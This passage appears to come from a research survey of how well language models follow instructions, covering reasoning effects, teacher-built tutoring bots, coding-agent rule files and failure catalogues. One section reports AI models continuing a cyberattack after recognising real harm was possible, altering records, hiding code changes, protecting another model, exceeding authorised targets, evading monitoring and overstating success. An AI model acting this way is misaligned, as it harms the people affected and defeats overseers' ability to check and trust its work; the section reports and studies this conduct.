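| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 26.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.6% | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Thinking lowered the contradiction rate for most models, though not for the smallest Qwen. It may help more than these figures suggest, because when a response with thinking off included draft reasoning, the judge recorded a contradiction in that draft as leaked reasoning instead.

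The lowest rates are very uncertain. Human annotators agreed with only 54% of the contradictions the judge reported in a set of calibration responses. That set contained an unusually high share of faulty responses, and false alarms would make up a larger share of the reports where real contradictions are rarer. GPT-5.5's rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about three responses. The benchmark also favors prompts that had caused trouble before, so none of these rates describes ordinary use.

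### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes give instructions about the reasoning itself, such as to keep it short or write it in the user's language. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such instructions in *ReasonIF*. They attached one instruction to each of 300 mathematics and science questions and applied it either to the reasoning trace or to the final response. On average, six open-weight models followed the instruction in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of final responses.

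| Instruction | Result in traces |
|---|---|
| Use a given language | At least 27% for every model, and 100% for DeepSeek R1 |
| Write in JSON | 0% for every model |
| Write in capital letters | 0% for every model |

The other instructions were a word limit, a closing disclaimer and a ban on commas. Models would sometimes have complied even without the instructions, because the researchers set each word limit so that about 20% of a model's ordinary traces would meet it, and one of the seven languages was English. A model that ignored every instruction and reasoned in English would score about 6% overall, so a score of 15.6% is only weak evidence of control over the trace.

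A likely reason is that training gives a correct answer the same reward whether the trace is in ordinary prose or in capital letters. When Kwon and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on traces that followed such instructions, its compliance rose from 11% to 27%. This gain is small, given that the same models often follow these instructions in their replies.

### Whether reasoning helps the answer obey

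Studies from 2025 mostly found that reasoning made models' final answers follow instructions less closely. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary prompts with prompts that told models to reason step by step. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. All the models also did worse with reasoning on ComplexBench, whose instructions depend on each other.

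Li and colleagues read the cases where reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with tasks such as producing valid JSON or using the letter "q" six times, but it hurt when the model focused on content and failed to meet a word limit, or added a helpful comment when the instructions allowed none. Having a model review and revise its answer often worked better. Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.6% without reasoning, 57.7% with it and 74.3% with a review.

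Telling a model to think step by step adds an instruction, unlike switching on a built-in reasoning mode. On ComplexBench, the added instruction lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 2.8 points, while its built-in mode lowered it by 0.8.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF, a set of 420 mathematics problems with one to three constraints each. The best model, Qwen3 14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of its responses. Constraints also lowered mathematical accuracy, which for Qwen3 14B fell from 71.4% to 64.3%.

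Responses with longer traces broke more constraints in MathIF, but harder problems also produce longer traces. Fu and colleagues therefore lengthened one small model's traces by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop reasoning, and compliance fell. Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace raised Qwen3 32B's task-level pass rate from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its accuracy in mathematics from 70.0% to 63.8%. The higher pass rate supports the idea that a model can lose track of a constraint during a long trace, although repeating the constraint might help however long the trace is.

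They also trained a small model to reason at greater length and report that compliance steadily fell. Task-level pass rates were 19.1%, 16.4%, 16.9% and 14.3% as the maximum length rose from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is weaker, because with 420 problems some of these differences could be chance.

### Which constraints improve and which get worse

Senthil Kumar, in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (June 2026), tested models whose thinking can be turned on or off without changing the model or the prompt. The scoring program received only the final answer. Thinking slightly lowered the IFEval scores of all five sizes of Qwen3 and slightly raised those of three of the four Hunyuan models. The table shows five of the nine models.

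| Model | Tasks passed, thinking off | Tasks passed, thinking on | Passed only with thinking | Passed only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |

Thinking barely changed the totals, but it turned a pass into a failure or the reverse on 10% to 24% of the prompts. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's constraint types by how thinking affected them. Five types that involve counting across the text or coordinating its parts improved by 5.3 points on average in Qwen3. Nine types that require an exact form, which one stray word or punctuation mark can break, fell by 8.5 points. The remaining 11 did not consistently improve or decline.

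Because the groups came from Qwen3's results, the split in Qwen3 can't confirm the pattern, but the same split appeared in Hunyuan. With thinking, constraints in the planning group improved by 10.6 to 20.1 points in every Hunyuan model, and those in the exact-form group fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points. So the two families' totals could move in opposite directions even though thinking helped and hurt the same groups of constraints in both.

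Thinking makes models worse at following rules about exact form, and much of this loss comes from longer answers, since each extra sentence is another chance to break the rule. Among Qwen3 answers of similar length, the loss from thinking shrank to about 2 points. This comparison leaves out the prompts where thinking changed the length most, so it may understate the loss.

The traces also show that a model can discuss a constraint and still violate it. For the planning group, how closely a trace discussed the constraint had almost no relation to whether the answer complied. Some of the violations are probably the realization failures that Kariyappa and Suh describe, in which the model reasons correctly but doesn't act on its reasoning.

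### Why later studies found gains

On ComplexIF, reasoning raised the task-level pass rates of two Qwen3.5 models by 12 and 15 points, in large part because of the benchmark's constraints. A model can plan how to meet some of them in its trace, such as the chain of last and first words. Many of IFEval's constraints, such as writing in lowercase, can be met without planning, so reasoning helps less there and can do more harm. ComplexIF also spreads its constraints over a conversation, and a model can use its trace to gather them before it answers.

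The models also differ. In Li and colleagues' tests, small models that had not been trained to reason lost the most, and the strongest models lost little. Qwen3.5 is newer than the models in the 2025 studies, and a model trained to satisfy constraint checkers after reasoning may violate fewer easy constraints. Nobody has separated this effect from that of the harder constraints. Doing so would require running the 2025 tests on the newer models with reasoning on and off.

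Comparisons between different models can also mislead. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) first reported that reasoning models were worse at holding back advice in emotional conversations, but the three reasoning models also differed from the others in age and training. Eleven comparisons with thinking on and off in the same model found no effect, and the paper withdrew the claim.

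The effect of reasoning also varies by task outside instruction following. On CRTBench, reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's logical consistency, while GPT-5.4 improved on nested negation but got worse on quantifiers. A developer who needs an exact format would do well to test the model on that format with and without reasoning, because an average over many constraints can hide a loss on one of them.

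### Agreement on the same wrong answer

A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The main comparison used Qwen3 8B and 32B with thinking on and off. Each answered every question in five mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks eight times.

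Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a question has *n* wrong answers, and *n*ₐ of them give the particular answer *a*, the probability is

*C* = Σₐ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

Suppose five of eight answers are wrong, and four of those five are "12" and the other is "15". Then *C* is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4), or 0.6. If all five wrong answers were different, *C* would be 0.

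| Benchmark | Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Qwen3 8B | 0.650 | 0.771 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Qwen3 32B | 0.609 | 0.744 |

The probability rose in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. GPQA Diamond has three wrong options per question, so random choices among them would match only a third of the time. Thinking reduces errors and may leave only the most tempting ones, which would itself raise the probability. To rule this out, Althoubi compared only questions on which the model made at least two errors in each mode. Thinking still raised the probability in all nine combinations with enough questions.

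The harm to voting is nonetheless small. A vote is likely to be wrong mainly on questions where fewer than half of the answers are correct, and reasoning cut the share of such questions from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers closed about a quarter of the gap between a single answer's accuracy and 100%, whether or not the models reasoned. Giving more weight to answers that the model seemed more confident in didn't help, as none of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

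A reasoning model's repeated answers are therefore right more often overall, but when the model is wrong, disagreement among them gives less warning. Agreement can also mislead in models without a reasoning mode. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure comes from runs by students who didn't record the exact model version, and some of the agreement came from the model's preference for certain option positions.

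## Observations of chatbots and coding agents in real use

Most of the experiments so far used instructions that researchers chose because they could check whether the model followed them. Teachers, programmers and companies write instructions to get work done, and for many of these, the output doesn't show whether the model complied. Researchers who study real use look through logs and finished work for the failures that are visible there. This shows which failures people run into, but it is harder to tell what causes them, because the users, tasks and instructions all vary at once.

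### Chatbots that teachers set up

Between February 2025 and July 2026, college teachers in an online course on AI in education built 217 chatbots on Playlab, a nonprofit platform. Teachers write a bot's instructions in ordinary language and share the bot through a link. *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 900 conversations with the 35 bots that reached their intended users, mostly students. The researchers had both the transcripts and the teachers' instructions, so they could compare what each bot did with what its teacher had asked for. When they exported the data, most of the 35 bots ran on Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.6, but older models probably handled the earlier conversations.

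They sorted failures into 29 codes in four categories.

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Factual (7) | Incorrect content; incomplete or vague content; contradicting itself; ignoring supplied course material; doing something the teacher forbade; drifting off the task; refusing a legitimate request |
| Workflow (9) | Student leaves before reaching the goal; student's question unanswered; bot's own question dropped; broken or cut-off output; repetition; several questions at once; skipped required step; wrong language or format; no explanation of what the bot does |
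| Diagnostic (6) | Teaching before finding out what the student knows; wrong level; missing a student's mistake; marking a correct answer wrong; ignoring signs of confusion or frustration; misreading the request |
| Pedagogical (7) | Giving the answer too early; withholding it behind too many hints; too much content at once; unsuitable teaching method; student barely engaged; poor feedback; no change after a correction |

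In 53.8% of the conversations, the bots skipped a required step, typically an opening check-in or a closing summary. In 16.6%, they did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden, such as writing a student's essay. They gave incorrect content in 10.1% and contradicted themselves in at most 10%.

Liu and colleagues describe the most frequent failures as lapses in following the teacher's intent, but this fits some codes better than others. Skipping a step goes against what the teacher wrote, whereas presenting too much content at once is a fault by general standards of teaching, whether or not the teacher mentioned it. Skipped steps are also not always the bot's fault. In the 28% of conversations that ended after a single exchange, the student left before the bot could write a closing summary, and the code's definition makes no exception for this.

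Two of the researchers first labeled the same 45 conversations independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71 (Cohen's kappa). They resolved their disagreements, revised the label definitions, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the new definitions with ten other conversations as examples. The model's labels for the 45 conversations matched the researchers' final labels with a kappa of 0.85, and it then labeled the remaining conversations. Both kappas pool all 29 labels, so agreement on skipped steps alone could be higher or lower. The 0.85 may be slightly too high because the researchers had revised the definitions after discussing those same 45 conversations.

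A few popular bots dominate the results, because the 53.8% figure gives every conversation equal weight and five of the 35 bots account for 56.4% of the conversations. Half of the bots have fewer than ten conversations each. A single bot can also account for most cases of a failure. A physics tutor gave the answer too early in about 54% of its 113 conversations, which is roughly 61 of the approximately 77 cases across all 35 bots. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how a typical teacher's bot behaves.

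### Adding instructions to the teaching bots

Liu and colleagues then tested whether additional instructions would reduce the six most common failures. They took the ten most used bots and recruited 200 US college students, who each played the bot's intended user for at least three minutes. A random half of the students got the original bot. The other half got a version with three additions:

- an opening message in which the bot introduces itself;
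- a list of what the teacher expects the student to do, which the model draws up beforehand from the teacher's instructions;
- six prompts, each aimed at one of the common failures, which accompany the teacher's instructions at every turn.

The average number of different target failures per conversation fell 65.2%, from 1.406 to 0.489. The trial figures in the table weight all ten bots equally.

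| Failure | Real conversations | Trial, original bots | Trial, added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Didn't explain what it does | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Too much content at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something forbidden | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |

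Reductions in the two kinds of overload made up nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Skipped steps fell by about 12 points but remained the most common of the six failures, even though the bot now had a separate list of what the student still had to do. Asking one question at a time is a simple rule that applies to every reply, whereas following a teacher's workflow requires keeping track of which steps are complete.

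In Vasileva's experiment, each added constraint made the others harder to meet. The three additions in this trial instead helped the bots follow the teacher's instructions, probably because they explained how to do so rather than adding unrelated demands. But they also described the failures that the judge would look for, so the revised bots in effect had the grading criteria. The trial can't show which addition mattered most, because every revised bot had all three.

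The share of conversations in which the bot gave the answer too early rose from 6.0% to 9.8%, while excessive hints fell from 17.5% to 0.8%. Pushing a tutor to be brief and ask fewer questions may lead it to give away the solution. The trial measured the bots' behavior but not students' learning, so it doesn't show whether the drop in excessive hints was worth the increase in early answers.

### Project rules for coding agents

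Programmers who use coding agents often keep standing rules in a project file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads when it starts work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents' work matched such rules. The study linked 621 versions of these files to 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 public projects while each version was in force.

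Most of the text in the files turned out to be impossible to check. The table shows how many instructions remained after each step.

| Requirement | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| A language model identified it as a possible instruction | 14,902 |
| The file states it directly | 10,324 |
| It describes a concrete action | 8,726 |
| Compliance would show in the changed files | 6,552 |
| The researchers obtained a script to check it | 4,123 |
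| At least one commit changed a relevant type of file | 2,053 |

Only 13.8% of the candidates passed every step. "Run the linter" clearly tells the agent to use a program that looks for faults in code, but it fails the fourth step because the finished files don't show whether the agent did so. Losses also varied by subject, and Voria and colleagues obtained scripts for 75.6% of the observable rules about configuration but only 48.5% of those about security. The results therefore describe rules that are easy to check from files, not everything the programmers asked for.

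For each of the 2,053 rules, Voria and colleagues calculated the share of relevant commits that complied. The mean was 59.8% and the median was 100%. These two averages differ so much because few rules had a rate in between:

- Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit.
- They followed 37.3% in none.
- They followed only 8.3% in some commits and not in others.

Small samples explain part of this split, since 540 of the rules had only one relevant commit and so could only score 0% or 100%. But among the rules with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still scored 0% or 100%. If every rule had an independent 60% chance of compliance in each commit, only about 9% of the rules with five commits would do so. So the rules, or the scripts that checked them, must differ from one another in ways that persist across commits.

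### How far to trust the checking scripts

A small code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, wrote the scripts. For each rule, it wrote ten scripts and ten tests, and each test had one made-up commit that followed the rule and one that broke it. The researchers accepted a script if it passed at least two of the tests and another script passed most of the same tests. This standard was lenient, and when one of the researchers read 94 accepted scripts, only 67 (71.3%) checked the rule correctly.

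The most common mistake was treating an example as a requirement. If a file illustrates a naming rule with one particular filename, a faulty script may fail every commit that uses another. Other scripts were too lenient, and 62.3% of the accepted scripts reported compliance when given a commit with no relevant files. Voria and colleagues excluded such commits by file type, but a rule about one Python file would still be checked against a commit that changed a different Python file.

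Both kinds of mistake can contribute to the split between rules that agents always follow and rules that they never follow. A faulty script tends to repeat its mistake on every commit, so it can put a rule at 0% or 100% whatever the agent does. With roughly three in ten scripts faulty, a good part of the 37.3% could be rules that agents did follow. Voria and colleagues describe their non-compliance rate as a minimum because lenient scripts lower it, but overly strict scripts raise it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

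The scripts also read whole files, not just the lines the agent changed, so they may attribute an earlier violation, or someone else's compliance, to an agent that edited one function in an old file.

### Differences between categories and agents

The next table shows the average compliance for the categories with at least 40 rules.

| Category | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
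|---|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 62 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Build | 48 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Implementation details | 1,022 | 63.6% | 100% |
| Documentation | 340 | 60.2% | 100% |
| Configuration and environment | 99 | 56.3% | 100% |
| Testing | 270 | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Architecture | 40 | 38.2% | 0% |
| Development process | 50 | 34.0% | 0% |

Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing, and this difference held when the researchers left out rules with few relevant commits. The low rate for rules about development process, such as how to format commit messages, is less certain because only seven of those 50 rules had five or more relevant commits.

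Copilot complied with 66.0% of its rules on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot also led Claude Code among rules with more evidence. These results aren't a fair ranking of the agents, because each worked on different projects with different rules and the comparison doesn't adjust for either.

Compliance doesn't show that the file had any effect, because Voria and colleagues never observed the same agent doing the same work without the rule. If a file asks for function names such as "getUser" and every existing function in the project already follows that style, an agent would probably copy it even without reading the file. The programmer may even have written the rule to describe what the project already did. Non-compliance is easier to interpret when the script is correct, since if an agent loaded the file and then violated it, the file wasn't enough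 to make it comply.

### An experiment in which the file was the cause

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested the effect of a configuration file with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. The rule told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". The study ran 1,650 sessions on two projects, and a program checked 16,050 functions. Without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions. With a 250-line file and the rule near the top, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions. The file clearly caused the compliance, but about a third of the functions still lacked the comment.

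McMillan then varied the file in four ways that programmers often worry about. These results are also for Sonnet 4.6.

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One, two or four files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory rule in another file, absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

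None of these changes had a detectable effect. The evidence for this is strongest for length and contradiction, where a further analysis favored no effect over a sizable one. For position and the number of files, the experiment rules out differences of more than about six points, but not smaller ones.

The result for length is compatible with the experiments on long lists of constraints, because a 500-line project file doesn't place 500 demands on each function, and McMillan scored only one rule, which was very easy to follow. The result for contradiction is more surprising, because the second file banned ordinary comments inside functions. Perhaps the model treated the @tracked comment as an exception because the main file explained that it was for an internal audit system. A more direct contradiction might have had more effect.

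The task affected how often the model added the comment much more than the file did. Sonnet 4.6 added it to 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page, but to only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Only the sidebar task mainly involved changing old code, so the experiment can't show whether old code caused the lower rate.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, with the odds of compliance dropping by an average of 5.6% for each additional function. At that pace, a rate of 70% would fall to about 57% after ten more functions. The decline varied widely. For one type of file in the analytics task, compliance fell from 98% in the first three functions to 14% after the fifteenth, while a task that added a login system showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed this pattern while analyzing the data and had not planned to test for it, so a new experiment is needed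 to confirm it.

This kind of partial compliance can look like complete failure when each commit is marked only as a pass or a fail. In McMillan's main set of sessions, about 63% of functions had the comment, but only 34% of sessions had it in every function. If a script like those of Voria and colleagues required the comment in every function, it would have failed the other 66% of sessions. Within each commit, agents may have usually followed some of the rules that Voria and colleagues recorded as never followed.

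The models in this experiment are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, and McMillan's data show no simple trend in compliance from older to newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 54.9% of the time, less often than Sonnet 4.6 with the same file. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a later version of Claude Code with a different reasoning setting, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question instead of writing code.

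### What developers' objections measure

Users' reactions are also evidence, and using them doesn't require a script for each rule. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public projects, up to September 2026. The programmers had chosen to install a tool that records their sessions. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back against the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions are included.

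A language model labeled each message as a correction, a rejection, a report that something didn't work, or no pushback. These examples from its instructions show why the total is not a count of ignored instructions:

| User's message | Label | Did the agent ignore an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| "I said X not Y" | Correction | Probably |
| "on second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | No, the user changed the request |
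| "undo that" | Rejection | Impossible to tell from the message |
| "the tests are failing" | Failure report | Not necessarily, since the code may just contain a bug |

The labels deliberately include cases where the user changed their mind. They also include cases where the user had left something out, so the agent had no instruction to follow. But users don't push back when they don't notice a broken rule or don't care enough to mention it, and a programmer who gives up and discards all the work may leave no session in the data. The number of ignored instructions could therefore be lower or higher than the pushback rate suggests.

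The labels are only fairly accurate. On 100 prompts that two people had also labeled, the model was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback and 67% of the time about which kind. The two people agreed on whether a message was pushback for 94% of the prompts, so better labeling is possible, but Baumann and colleagues chose a cheaper model because each judgment required reading the whole session up to that point.

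Individual sessions can be more informative than the total. In one, a user asked the agent to update a README file, which describes a project, and it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite several corrections. In both sessions the agent clearly failed to follow instructions, and a count of only such cases would be more useful here than the 46%.

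Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so users usually discovered a misunderstanding after the work was done. Even so, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or higher on a 100-point scale of success. A user who pushes back several times can still get what they wanted in the end.

### Company instructions with the same questions

Companies' chatbots have different instructions and customers, so their logs are a poor way to compare models. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) instead gave 13 models the same 600 questions, which engineers at the chatbot company Yellow.ai had selected from its internal tests. Each question came with background information and one of five sets of instructions. One set limited an IT support assistant to four sentences and 100 words. The material was realistic, but the study did not observe real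 customers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, listed every instruction each response violated and separately assessed whether the answer was correct. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Violations in 600 responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 660 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,077 | 86% |
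| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 1,094 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 1,202 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 76% |

Even GPT-5 averaged more than one violation per response. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini gave equally accurate answers, but GPT-4.1 mini broke 47% more instructions. As in the tests by Farajidizaji and Raina, a model's skill at a task does not always match how well it follows instructions.

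Tripathi and colleagues' results are mixed on whether reasoning models do better, although they conclude that these models consistently do. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, both without reasoning, had far fewer violations than the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which had 1,061. The fairest comparison is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested both with and without thinking. Thinking reduced its violations by 9%.

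The counts can't be converted into pass rates. The judge decided for itself which explicit and implied rules applied to each question, so the number of rules a response could break is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged its own responses and ranked third of the 13.

Some violations may have been unavoidable. The IT assistant's instructions require the reply "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to any request outside its subject, but another prompt, given to all the models, requires a different apology for these requests. A model can't give both replies, so the judge may have counted a violation when the model used the apology from the shared prompt. Such conflicts are easy to create when a company combines instructions from several places, so a high violation count may partly reflect conflicts in the prompt.

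### Failures that are not a lack of ability

Models sometimes break instructions they are able to follow, though most of these studies treat a broken instruction as a mistake. In Unfinished-Bench, agents often wrote down a rule and then broke it to finish a task. AI companies have reported similar behavior in their own models.

Anthropic assessed several incidents in which Claude models took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then had Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but continued the attack. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack.

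In those incidents, the models pursued the assigned task too far. Anthropic has separately described case studies in which a model works against the user's instructions for its own purpose, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. The behavior includes altering records and hiding a change to code. A checker that looks only at the finished work could miss both, because the model has changed the evidence the checker relies on.

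OpenAI has tested whether models go beyond an authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This large drop suggests that developers can reduce the behavior. But OpenAI based the test on one known incident, so it may not cover other ways of exceeding an instruction.

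These tests put models in situations designed to bring out the behavior, so their rates don't apply to everyday work. The SWE-chat sessions give a better idea of how often it happens there. Baumann and colleagues report that a team at Transluce, an AI research organization, found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of the sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. These rates are far below the 46% for user pushback, but a user is less likely to notice and object to a false claim of success than to code that doesn't run.

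## Surveys and catalogues of failures

To find kinds of failure that experiments weren't designed to measure, researchers collect cases in which a model went wrong and sort them into categories. The categories depend on which cases they collect and what they sort by, so the same failure can have different names in two careful catalogues.

### From single cases to categories

Researchers usually start by describing what went wrong in each case. They group similar descriptions and define each group. Two or more people then independently label the cases again using the definitions and measure how often they agree. Frequent disagreement usually means the definitions are unclear.

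In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure on a small scale. They asked 26 college students to use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks and to report conversations that seemed worth reflecting on. Each report included a link to the conversation, its purpose, a comment on how it went and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. Of the 206 reports, 194 still had a working link.

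Two of the researchers each labeled every conversation. They read the student's purpose and comment before the transcript, and recorded a failure only if the comment or rating showed that the student's goal wasn't met. They then settled each disagreement by discussion. They calculated how often they had agreed before then but don't report the figure, so readers can't tell how clear the definitions were.

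### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement can be misleading when a failure is rare. Suppose Ann and Bob read the same 100 replies and each decide which ones contain a contradiction.

| | Bob: contradiction | Bob: none |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: contradiction | 3 | 2 |
| Ann: none | 3 | 92 |

Ann and Bob agree on 95 of the 100 replies. But both nearly always answer "none", so they would often agree even without reading them. Ann finds a contradiction in 5% of the replies and Bob in 6%. If their labels were unrelated, both would answer "contradiction" 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of the time and "none" 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of the time, so they would agree 89.6% of the time by chance.

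Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance, it is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.52

By a common convention, kappa values between 0.41 and 0.60 indicate moderate agreement. The value is so low because Ann and Bob agreed on only three of the eight replies in the table that at least one of them flagged. If each had found contradictions in half of the replies, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90. The LLM judges in ComplexIF had the same problem because they passed most constraints.

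A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people can share the same misunderstanding.

### What the students reported

Ojewale and Encarnación's team found a failure in 45 of the 194 conversations, or 23%.

| Failure type | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the request or framed it unhelpfully | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction, reason unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
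| Repeated attempts without a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or lack of a capability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing sources that the student had asked for | 1 | 4.00 |
| No failure observed | 149 | 4.54 |

Almost a quarter of the failures are in the category for unexplained dissatisfaction, which Ojewale and colleagues use when they can't tell why a student was dissatisfied, so it isn't a distinct kind of failure. One student, for example, complained that some writing "still sounded very AI". Without this category, the researchers would have had to guess at a cause or leave out the complaint.

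The table has no separate category for ignored instructions or for contradictions, so it can't show how often either happened. An ignored word limit, for example, might be counted under misinterpretation if the student had to repeat the limit, or under repeated attempts if repeating it didn't help.

Conversations with at least one follow-up message failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for single exchanges. Ojewale and colleagues conclude that a long conversation is a sign of difficulty. Some of this difference comes from their definitions, because one type of failure, failure after repeated attempts, requires more than one exchange. Without the ten failures of that type, the rate for longer conversations would be about 22%. The students also chose which conversations to report, so these rates don't describe their ordinary use.

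### Searching half a million conversations

Students' reports are slow to collect, and public collections already contain far more conversations. In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) looked for failures in 507,729 English conversations from 2025 in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They wanted to test search engines on queries that are hard to match by topic or wording. In one example, an auditor wants conversations in which the user sets a formatting rule and the model breaks it several turns later without correcting itself.

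GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, screened every conversation and flagged 14,743 (2.9%) for errors of any kind. Software grouped similar error descriptions. GPT-5 merged the groups into named types of failure, then wrote 40 search queries, each describing one type. A final check removed conversations that didn't match their query.

Even the best search engine put only 23% of the matching conversations among its first 100 results for these queries. GPT-5.2 put 83% among its first 100 when it ranked a much smaller pool that was sure to include the known matches. The model could recognize a failure when it read the conversation, but the search engines rarely found the right conversations. A dropped instruction is hard to search for because often nobody in the conversation mentions that it was dropped.

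The 2.9% is the share of conversations that one small model, GPT-5.4 nano, flagged, so it can't serve as a failure rate. Tchuindjo and colleagues checked the flagged conversations further, but a failure the model missed could easily be left out of the catalogue. Some failures also leave no sign in the transcript. One student's conversation had 16 follow-ups, none of its text pointed to a failure, and the student rated it 4 out of 5. The only evidence of failure was the student's comment that the answers were inaccurate about 10% of the time.

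### ErrorMap

Benchmarks produce thousands of wrong answers, usually with no record of what went wrong in each. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the cataloguing procedure for such answers. Their method, ErrorMap, uses the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for every step:

1. The model receives a question and a wrong answer, along with a reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models if these are available.
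2. It lists what a correct answer needs, and checks the wrong answer against each item on the list, quoting evidence.
3. It identifies the first major error and describes it in a short label of its own wording.
4. It sorts the labels into no more than 25 categories with definitions, revising the categories as it reads more batches of labels.
5. It assigns each error to one category.
6. It divides each category into smaller ones in the same way, up to three levels deep.

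One problem is to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found (10, 10, 1), (10, 1, 10) and (1, 10, 10) in its working, but gave only the last of these in its final answer. ErrorMap labelled this error "Incomplete solution set".

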